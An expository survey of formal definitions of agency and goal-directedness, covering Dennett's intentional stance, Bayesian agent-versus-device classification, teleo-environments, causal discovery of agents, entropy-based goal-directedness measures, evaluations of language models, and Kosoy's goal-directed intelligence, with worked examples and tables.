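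Dennett's rules for attributing desires exclude the reversed pair, in which someone has the opposite goal and fails at it perfectly. Under these rules, we assume that the system is perfectly rational, revise downwards where necessary, and attribute the desires it ought to have. For people, these include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer will also conclude that the woman with the tremor wants her water, since a wish to spill it would need a special explanation, but this conclusion comes from the rules rather than from her behaviour. The rules do not clearly settle what people want when they contradict or deceive themselves. In such cases, he thinks there is no fact about exactly what the person believes and wants.

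If an agent is whatever we find easiest to predict by its goals, a cleverer observer might find no agents at all. Dennett replies that even Martians who could predict our movements from physics would be missing something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market would react the same way. The Martians could predict the actual movements without noticing that the others would have had the same effect. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

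Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that attributing a goal to a system is justified when the goal unifies behaviors that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that these activities share except that they lead to food. A thermostat's responses all come from one mechanism, which already unifies them without a goal.

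### Calculating the probability of an agent

Orseau and colleagues start with a record of a system's inputs, x, and outputs, y. They call a system a *device* if we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs, with no goal. The observer gives each possible device d a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages their predictions:

P(y | x, device) = Σ w_d × P(y | x, d)

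To describe the system as an agent, the observer lists possible goals. For each goal u, the observer works out which actions would be best at every step, and assumes that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. A second weighted average covers the goals:

P(y | x, agent) = Σ w_u × P(y | x, u)

If the observer initially considers both kinds of description equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

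P(agent | x, y) = P(y | x, agent) / [P(y | x, agent) + P(y | x, device)]

The averages automatically penalise complicated explanations. If thousands of devices are possible, each gets a small weight, so a device must fit the record much better than the alternatives to make up for its small weight.

The error rate ε is unknown, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. When there are two actions and one of them is better at every step, an agent that takes the better action on k of T steps gets the likelihood

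1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Nine good moves out of ten therefore have a likelihood of 1/(11 × 10), or 1/110. With more actions, the formula divides the probability equally among the best actions and equally among the rest.

### Circles, balloons and walls

The test of the method uses a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. An object moves up, down, left or right, and an experimenter can steer it along any path. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a particular balloon. A device reacts only to its last move and to whether the cell in front of it is empty, a wall or a balloon of a particular colour. This gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of fixed reactions. The average over devices also includes partly random reactions.

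The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower score means a better description.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

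For the straight path, the scores differ by 6.85, so the path is e^6.85, or about 940, times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore 940/941, or 99.9%. The method also classifies the object on the slow route as an agent, by an even wider margin. It therefore tolerates a good deal of inefficiency when the goal is hard to reach.

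Blind guessing, which gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, scores 34.7 over 25 steps. The agent description of the circles scores worse than this, while the device description scores far better because it learns quickly. The first time the object meets a situation, every reaction has a probability of 1/4, but the probability of the same reaction again rises to 2/5 the next time, then 1/2, and so on. Over 100 steps, blind guessing scores 138.6, which is better than both descriptions of the random path. The method gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving object is a device only because it compares just devices and agents, and the agent description scores even worse. This is still the right answer for Shah's randomly twitching robot.

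The score of 30.30 for the path with two targets depends on an assumption by Orseau and colleagues that the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without this assumption, the agent score is 92.14 and the path looks like the work of a device. The assumption is reasonable because people do change their minds, but it also treats some of their mistakes as changes of goal. The naive walker who sets off for the café and gives in to the doughnut shop would count as an efficient agent who first wanted one and then the other. The method would correctly classify her as an agent, but its result would not show that she gave in to temptation.

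In another test, the object turned whenever it met a wall. The printed scores are 20.09 for a device and 45.55 for an agent, a difference of 25.46, but the probability printed beside them corresponds to a difference of about 17.24. With either difference, the object is almost certainly a device. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reaction explains the turning better than a desire to avoid walls. Their calculation did not compare these two explanations, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

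### Which strange readings remain

The definition can fail even on a stone. Suppose a stone is already falling through this grid and falls ten more cells, straight towards a balloon further down. The goal of reaching that balloon has a weight of 1/4, and ten best moves out of ten have a likelihood of 1/11, so the agent likelihood is at least 1/44. The device likelihood is

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

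The observer therefore assigns a probability of at least 87% to the stone being an agent, and above 99% after 100 cells. This results from the two averages. A device may have any mixture of four reactions in each situation, so the observer has three unknown probabilities to learn per situation, while an agent has a single unknown error rate. If we gave a quarter of the device weight to the rule "repeat the last move" with one unknown error rate, the two descriptions would be about equally good. Moving the balloon and dropping the stone again would also reveal the mistake, but the definition does not require the observer to try this.

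This treatment of errors lets the reversed pair back in. With two actions, C(T, k) is the same for k good moves as for k bad ones, so "always takes the better action" and "always takes the worse action" have the same likelihood. Reversing a goal swaps the better and worse actions, so no record can be evidence for a goal over its opposite. This can happen with four actions too. If a balloon lies up and to the right in open space, two moves bring the object closer and two take it further away. On the goal of reaching the balloon, an object that always retreats from it then scores as well as one that always approaches.

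We can prevent this by assuming that ε is at most 1/2. Ten good moves out of ten are then 2,047 times as likely as ten bad ones. But this cap gives the wrong answer about people who err more than half the time. Suppose the woman's hand shakes on nine reaches out of ten, and the observer considers two goals, a shaking hand and a steady one. Without the cap, both goals have a likelihood of 1/110. With it, the goal of shaking is about 170 times as likely as the goal of keeping still, so the observer would treat her frequent mistakes as what she wants.

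The grid experiments exclude the own-behaviour pair because their list of goals does not include it. If the list had included a reward for going round in circles, the circling object might have counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version without such lists, in which every computable device is possible and its weight depends on its description length. These devices include a program that can plan for any goal, so translating an agent into a device adds at most a fixed number of bits. A deterministic device can also be translated into an agent by using an indicator reward, which adds a roughly fixed number of bits. The lengths of the two descriptions can then differ by at most a constant, however long we watch, and changing the programming language may change which one is shorter. In the grid, the difference can keep growing only because the devices there react to so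 little of their surroundings.

They suggest limiting these translations by also penalising computing time. But the penalty would count planning time for devices and not for agents, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To fix this, they propose doubling the length penalty on goals. This moves the border between agents and devices, but they give no independent reason for putting it there.

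The method also takes as given which object is the system and how its environment works. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective. They define agency relative to an observer's background knowledge and biases, whereas Dennett insists that the success of the intentional stance is objective.

### Beliefs and goals for a complete policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask the earlier question of which systems we can consistently describe as having beliefs and goals at all. They assume the observer knows the system's complete policy, including what it would do after any sequence of inputs. They then look for an imaginary world, which they call a *teleo-environment*, in which this policy would be the best one. This world receives the system's actions, produces its sensory inputs, and sometimes produces a success signal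 that the system cannot observe. The system's goal is to make success happen at least once.

Let S(π, E) be the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in teleo-environment E. The policy is optimal for E if

S(π, E) ≥ S(π′, E) for every other policy π′

If it is, we may consistently describe the system as believing that it lives in E and trying to succeed there. E doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings. The observer therefore has much more freedom than in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which takes the environment as known.

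An interpretation of this kind should also remain consistent as the system receives new information. McGregor and colleagues prove that if E suits the policy now, an updated version of E will suit the rest of the policy later. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not happened yet.

Suppose a woman wants at least one message to reach her brother. She sends a text but can't tell whether it arrived. There is a 90% chance that the mobile network is working, in which case the text has arrived and a second one would too. Otherwise, only a landline call will reach him. Her best second attempt is the landline call, because what she does next matters only if the text failed. An observer who sees only this second step might think she is certain the network is down, although she may think it is probably working. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always avoid this oddity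 by choosing another teleo-environment in which success happens at most once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works, and the behaviour is the same.

Several readings therefore fit one policy, and some of them are trivial. For example, if we interpret a system as believing that success is impossible, every policy is optimal, just as it is under a zero reward. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

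The proof constructs a world in which a given policy is the best one. At every step there is a 3/4 chance of success, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that departs on its first action has a 1/4 chance of never succeeding, and one that first departs on its third action has a 1/64 chance. The chance of failure shrinks the later the system departs but is never zero, so no other policy succeeds with probability 1. A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of other policies and at least one of those must do at least as well.

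The testing world is a version of the own-behaviour pair. It lets us describe a stone as believing that it must fall exactly as it does or lose all hope, and a person as believing the same about each of their fixed habits. The theorem lets us assign the twitching robot such a purpose only if its random number generator is really a deterministic program. If the randomness is genuine, some readings still fit the robot, but none makes its behaviour uniquely best.

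Dennett expected a system to allow fewer interpretations as it became more complex. A simple thermostat would work just as well connected to a water tank or a train, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. He argued that if we gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit almost no other role, and in practice we could interpret it in only one way. That may be true of sensible interpretations, but one can build a testing world for any deterministic system, however complex. McGregor and colleagues note that interpretations of the same policy can differ greatly in character. In this respect their result is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which fixes an agent's utility function except for its zero point and scale.

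They present the theorem as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues. If every deterministic behaviour is the best way of pursuing some goal, no pattern of behaviour is unique to agents. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they already accept that every system can be described as an agent or as a mechanism, and only ask which description does better. But the theorem still shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, so their verdicts must depend on how the possible goals, beliefs and devices are restricted or weighted.

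McGregor and colleagues do not propose their own weights. They acknowledge that their framework identifies which interpretations are consistent but not which are natural or useful, and they doubt that the trivial ones would help explain a real agent. They suspect that the way to identify the natural or useful ones is to consider an agent's limitations, such as a poor memory.

A version of a known puzzle, the absent-minded driver, illustrates this. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs the second one but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he turns off at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the best that anyone without a memory can do, and it succeeds a quarter of the time. Someone with a memory would take the second exit. Reading the coin-tossing driver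 as an agent who wants the second exit is not consistent over time, though. Once he has passed the first exit, he would do best to turn off at the next one, but he still tosses a coin.

A robot that picks between two movements at random behaves exactly like this driver. To attribute a purpose to the driver but not to the robot, an observer has to know that the driver is forgetful and is trying to get somewhere. The observer can't learn either fact from a record of coin tosses.

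## Must an agent's behaviour depend on what its actions cause?

The method of Orseau and colleagues can mistake a falling stone for an agent because it does not require the observer to move the balloon and drop the stone again. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on experiments of this kind. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

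Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. They add that comparing the lengths of descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues do, can't work for very simple systems. If a system only chooses between left and right, "it goes left" is already about as short as a description can be.

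### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse on ice, which starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The variables are the direction it chooses, its final position, and whether it gets cheese. One arrow runs from direction to position and another from position to cheese. The mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time.

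The graph does not contain these percentages, so Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that determines it. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for the cheese is the chance that it is on the right, and the mechanism for the direction is the mouse's decision rule. Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another.

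The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Arrows therefore run to the decision rule from both the mechanism that determines where the cheese is and the mechanism that determines how often the mouse slips.

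The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, so the experimenter has to keep the new arrangement for many trials and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle before measuring its decision rule. Picking up the mouse once and putting it in the left-hand square changes its position on that trial but none of the mechanisms.

### Labelling decisions and objectives

To draw the graph, the experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the two, and checks whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair of variables, including mechanisms, gives all the arrows.

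The experimenter then has to find out why the decision rule responds. The mouse cares about the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it eats. If the experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this graph, so the experimenter can't run the same test on it.

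An agent's response must also disappear when its choice has no effects. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese. This check excludes things whose behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to its consequences. For example, a stone would rise if somebody reversed gravity, but it would do so even if nothing depended on where it went.

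Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it passes both checks. Their algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility, or objective, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. In the example, the direction is a decision, the cheese is its objective, and the position is neither.

They prove that these labels are correct under five assumptions:

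- every agent's decisions affect its own objectives, and the resulting groups of decisions and objectives don't overlap between agents
- agents respond to every change by maximising their expected utility
- agents always settle ties in the same way
- only decisions respond for the sake of consequences
- the experimenter can set every mechanism at will

In the proof, the experimenter connects an objective directly to a choice so that one option is better, then reverses the connection. An agent that maximises utility has to change its choice.

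Failure to switch is weaker evidence. If the experimenter only reduces the chance of cheese on the right from 90% to 60%, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. It also won't switch if it hasn't noticed the change, and an experimenter usually has to judge from a mouse's behaviour what it has noticed.

The same experiments can reveal what a system is trying to influence. Suppose a program recommends articles to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. According to an earlier analysis, such a program has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from records of how users reacted to past recommendations, then changing how recommendations affect opinions would change the model, and therefore the program's policy.

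### When the choice of variables changes the answer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the observer includes. They illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its objective. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Leaving out the readings instead makes the thermometer the blueprint's objective.

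The number of agents in a graph also depends on its level of detail. In one kind of learning program, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each will bring. A detailed graph of this program contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser graph contains one. When a person and a robot share the same utility, which violates the first assumption, the algorithm mistakenly treats them as a single agent.

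Another choice is whether to count the process that created a system as part of the agent. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished policy generally does not.

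### What sensitivity to consequences rules out

The definition works well for the woman with the tremor. If someone moves the glass, she reaches somewhere else. If someone puts a lid on it, so that shaking no longer spills anything, her hand shakes as before. The shaking does not depend on its consequences, so an experimenter can treat it like the ice under the mouse, as something that comes between her choice and its result. A recording of her movements could not have justified treating the shaking this way. The method also works for the man who keeps leaving his desk to check the front door, if he still does so after someone installs a light on his desk that shows the door is locked.

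The algorithm works less well for temptation. The woman who wanted to eat at the vegetarian café will walk past the doughnut shop if it closes, so going in counts as a decision and the doughnut as an objective. Both labels are correct, but the algorithm produces a labelled graph, not a utility function, so it doesn't determine whether she values the café more.

We can also test the definition on the three degenerate pairs. The *own-behaviour pair* no longer makes a stone an agent, because a stone rewarded for falling as it does still never adapts. For the mouse, a simple reward for going right fails as soon as the mouse switches to going left. The observer could instead reward the mouse for doing whatever its policy prescribes, but Kenton and colleagues advise using only logically independent variables. "The mouse did what its policy prescribes" breaks this rule, because it can't be true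 when the mouse goes the other way.

The *indifferent pair* fails because of two of the assumptions, that agents maximise utility and that they always break ties in the same way. An agent with a zero reward has only ties to break, so under these assumptions it never changes its behaviour. A mouse that adapts must therefore want something. This argument does not apply to a planner that ignores rewards and returns whatever the mouse did in each arrangement. That planner is excluded by the assumption that agents maximise utility, not by the experiment.

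Requiring an agent's behaviour to depend on what its actions cause does not rule out the *reversed pair*. Suppose a mouse hates cheese and always picks the option it likes least. It goes right while the cheese is usually on the right, and left after the experimenter moves the cheese. It responds to every change exactly as a mouse that likes cheese and chooses well would, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish the two. The experimenter learns that cheese matters to the mouse, but has to assume that the mouse is trying to get it.

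### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the causal definition gives only a yes or no answer, and that the answer depends on which variables someone has labelled as mechanisms. If an observer draws the mouse's graph without mechanism variables, the algorithm finds no agent. The paper instead proposes a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, of how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

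To calculate it, we choose a utility function and consider every average level of utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, we take the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the *soft-optimal* policies, which follow the Boltzmann formula with every possible value of β, including negative and infinite ones. We then pick the one that best predicts the system's policy π:

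score = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

The sum is over the system's decisions, and the average is over what happens when the system follows π. The unit is the *nat* because the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a system chooses between two actions, one of which is better by 1 unit of utility. If it always takes the better action, the prediction is certain when β is infinite, and the score is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If it takes the better action 70% of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 70%, and the score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + ln 2, or about 0.08.

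| Better action taken | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.08 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the strength of the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.08 is weak evidence from one choice, but the evidence accumulates over repeated choices. If the canteen customer takes lentil soup on exactly 70 days out of 100, that record is about 3,700 times as likely under the best soft-optimal policy as under coin tosses.

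The lower half of the table shows that a system that always picks the worse action scores as high as one that always picks the better action. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and defend it, arguing that consistently bad results are no more likely to be an accident than consistently good ones. They also suggest a version that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than random. But this version would give the wrong answer about the woman whose hand shakes on nine reaches out of ten. If we count shaking and holding still as her two options, the original measure gives 0.37 both for wanting to shake and for wanting to hold still, and the signed version changes the second score to −0.37.

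### What the measure guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. If β were fixed, doubling all the utilities would make a mouse that always gets its cheese look more goal-directed. The multiplier can be negative, so the measure cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

They also prove that the score always lies between zero and the sum of ln(number of actions) over all decisions. The score is zero if the policy chooses uniformly at random, or if the system's decisions can't affect the utility function. It reaches the maximum if the policy is the single best or single worst one for the utility function.

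Another of their theorems concerns means and ends. Suppose a woman posts a form to get a refund, and her walk to the postbox affects the refund only by getting the form into the box. Her score for getting the form into the box is then at least as high as her score for getting the refund. This helps an observer who can't wait for the refund, but it also means the measure can't show whether she wants the money or just likes posting forms. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues can distinguish these two motives. If she stops posting the form when she learns that the refund no longer depends on it, posting was only a means.

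### Measuring an agent beside a cliff

For a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues find the best β step by step. They calculate the soft-optimal policy backwards from the last decision, using

Q(s, a) = average of [U + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s′, b))]

where U is the utility received at that step, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions b available there. If the observed policy earns more than the soft-optimal one, they raise β, and if it earns less, they lower it. There is only one peak, so this leads to the right answer. For the system that takes the better of two actions 70% of the time, the search starts at β = 0, where the prediction is 50%, and stops at 0.85.

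When the utility function is unknown, the method represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network together with β. This search can miss the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

They tested both methods in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The goal square gave 10 points, the cliff squares −10 and all others −1, and wind pushed the agent one square further up than intended 30% of the time. Otherwise optimal agents that chose 10% of their moves at random scored 2.4 when measured against the environment's own reward, and 26.1 against the best utility function the network found. At 50%, these scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 80% to 0.001 and 0.10.

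The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is a reason for caution in using the measure to identify goals. These agents were pursuing the environment's reward, with occasional slips, yet another utility function predicted their behaviour far better. This may be because they slipped as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent is more careful where mistakes lose more utility.

In another experiment, the team enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured optimal agents.

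| Goal squares | Environment's reward | Best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence of trying. The rise from 16.8 to 18.9 does not fit this pattern. The score for the best function stays high because the agents always head for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts their behaviour better than the true reward does. An observer who picked the highest-scoring function would wrongly conclude that the agent values only those squares.

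### What happens when any utility function is allowed

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions. For a stochastic policy, a trivial reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability predicts the policy perfectly when β is 1. The score is then the maximum minus the policy's entropy, so it measures only how predictable the system is.

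This can go badly wrong, as with the man who paces between his desk and the front door. The own-behaviour pair and its reversal both score ln 2 per step, the highest possible. The indifferent pair scores 0, because a zero reward predicts his actions no better than a random guess. The sensible explanation is that he wants to be at his desk, so the better action is always the one that takes him there or keeps him there. He takes that action at the door but never at the desk, which is half the time, so this explanation also scores 0.

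MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by measuring goal-directedness towards variables other than the system's actions, such as its location. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Allowing rewards to depend only on location rules out the own-behaviour pair for the pacing man. But a sentry who deliberately paces between two posts then also scores about 0, because whichever post we reward, he spends half his moves walking away from it.

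The restriction does not exclude the stone. If the observer treats up, down, left and right as the stone's options, a reward for being lower down makes falling the only optimal policy, and the stone scores the maximum of ln 4 per step. This measure compares such a goal only with random guessing, which almost any regular behaviour will beat, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared it with a simple mechanism.

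An experiment on consequences would expose the mistake. Something that wanted to be lower would climb out of a shallow hollow to reach a deep pit beside it, but a stone placed in the hollow stays there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating their measure under such interventions, but leave this to future work. Until then, they recommend treating the score as evidence that depends on the chosen variables, so a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong ones. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) casts doubt on whether better measurement can settle such questions. It argues that the ambiguities in attributing a goal, even to a mouse that may or may not want cheese, are not easily resolved, and that a working definition would have to draw on simulations of social practices.

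### Tests on language models

Both definitions have difficulty separating a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tackle this by testing ability separately. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result with the system's abilities − random result)

where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model's ability to measure blocks would allow 17 cm, and it actually builds 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

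In their version of this task, each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10% of its height, and the models could measure any number of times. The team first had each model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always picked the two blocks with the highest estimates. They used the same approach for other tasks, in which the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random distractions.

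They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1. Even the two most goal-directed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to score slightly below 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, although the margin of error included 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

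This approach would handle the woman with the tremor correctly, because her shaking would also appear in a separate test of how steadily she can hold a glass. It works only if failure on the small task shows inability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. For a smoker who wants to quit, it is hard to say what the small task would be. They also supply the goal themselves, so they can recognise a system that works against it. An observer who has to infer the goal can't do this. A model that measures too little may be pursuing some other goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

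*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B navigates grids with walls. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key every time. When the team removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, this changed what picking up the key causes, and the model mostly adapted. But 75% of its suboptimal moves still went towards the key, so an observer could infer a slight preference for keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association.

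They also tested whether the model's wrong moves made sense given its beliefs. They trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were among the best moves on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

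That conclusion needs some caution, because some wrong moves would look right even on an unrelated grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one in almost every condition. To test whether the internal map guides the model's moves, the team altered the model's internal activity so that it represented the agent or the goal in a different place. Altering a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map did not change the model's moves. They changed only when the team altered every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the answer.

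## Can goals be identified by how much skill the behaviour shows?

A locksmith who opens hundreds of different locks is probably trying to open them, although in principle she might want almost anything. Opening locks is easy to describe and hard to do, so it would be a strange coincidence if she were this good at it without trying. Vanessa Kosoy has based a definition of an agent on this kind of reasoning. Roughly, a system has a goal if the goal is much simpler than any behaviour that would achieve it as well as the system does.

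### Universal intelligence

The idea descends from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They place a policy in every world that a computer program could simulate, and average the rewards it would collect:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−length of the world's program) × (expected reward of π in that world)

The weights form the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward under this prior, has the highest score, but no computer could run it.

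*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a survey of Kosoy's research programme on the mathematics of agents, describes two limits of this measure. First, it depends heavily on the programming language. In some languages, the simplest worlds are ones where every action except one leads to permanent disaster, so the top-scoring agent repeats the same action for ever. Second, the reward is part of what the agent observes, so the measure judges every system by the same goal. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that we would be wrong to call a machine that makes paperclips stupid because it produces few staples.

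### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy lets the goal vary and charges for describing it. A policy π has a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + K(U) + g

The prior represents the system's beliefs about how the world works, and the utility function represents its goals. A policy does "at least as well" as π if its expected utility under these beliefs is no lower than π's. K is the description length in bits, and D(ζ) is the complexity of the prior, measured by how far it departs from the universal prior.

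Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a city. The simplest policy that delivers as many parcels takes 1,000 bits to describe, the goal of delivering them takes 100, and the robot's beliefs about the city take 200, so g is at most 1,000 − 100 − 200 = 700. Kosoy interprets g as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The score can't exceed the length of the policy, because the policy is one of those that do as well. This excludes the falling stone, since "always go down" takes perhaps ten bits to write and so no goal can give the stone a score above ten. But the sentry who paces between two posts also follows a very short policy, so his score is just as low even though he has a purpose. The definition can only detect goals that take some skill to achieve.

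Kosoy also had to prevent g from staying close to zero for a perfect agent. If a computer can work out the best policy for a given goal and beliefs, a program for that policy needs only the goal, the beliefs and a short instruction to do whatever is best. g is then close to zero because the program is only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs together. One solution is to count computing time as well as length. The other is to use the universal prior, under which no program can work out the best policy exactly, so AIXI has an infinite score.

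### The three degenerate pairs

Kosoy's definition assumes that the system is good at achieving its goals, so the observer has no planner to choose and only the reward in each degenerate pair matters. The table gives illustrative lengths in bits for the delivery robot, with 200 bits for its beliefs throughout.

| Supposed goal | Length of the goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Largest g |
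|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcels | 100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Nothing (zero reward) | 5 | 10 | −195 |
| Do exactly what it did | 1,000 | 1,000 | −200 |
| Prevent deliveries | 105 | 10 | −295 |

The indifferent pair has a zero reward, so every policy earns the same under it. A robot that never moves earns as much as the real one, and the policy of never moving is about ten bits long. This step assumes only that the language has a short program for some policy. The same step works for any goal that the system's actions can't affect.

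The own-behaviour pair fails because its reward function contains the policy. A short routine can turn the reward function back into a policy by trying each action and taking the one that earns the reward. If the routine is c bits long, some policy that does as well is at most c bits longer than the goal, so g can't be greater than c. This assumes that the reward function is computable and the number of actions is finite. An observer could leave out the beliefs, saving 200 bits, because the robot's behaviour is best under this reward function whatever it believes, but the score would still be about zero.

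A reader objected that this argument seems to apply to every system. Any policy fits a reward for behaving exactly as it does, and that reward is about as long as the policy, so the reader asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that it can't be more complex than that particular goal. A system gets a high score when some other goal is much shorter than every policy that achieves it at least as well as the system does.

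To exclude the reversed pair, we have to assume that the system does better at its real goal than some simple policy would. A robot that delivers parcels is worse at preventing deliveries than one that stays in the depot and delivers nothing. The assumption could fail for people whose efforts backfire in such complicated ways that no simple policy would do as much harm. Shah's example of people who unknowingly make a terrible future more likely might be such a case. We don't need the assumption to exclude the reversed own-behaviour pair, because no policy does worse by that pair's reward than the robot's.

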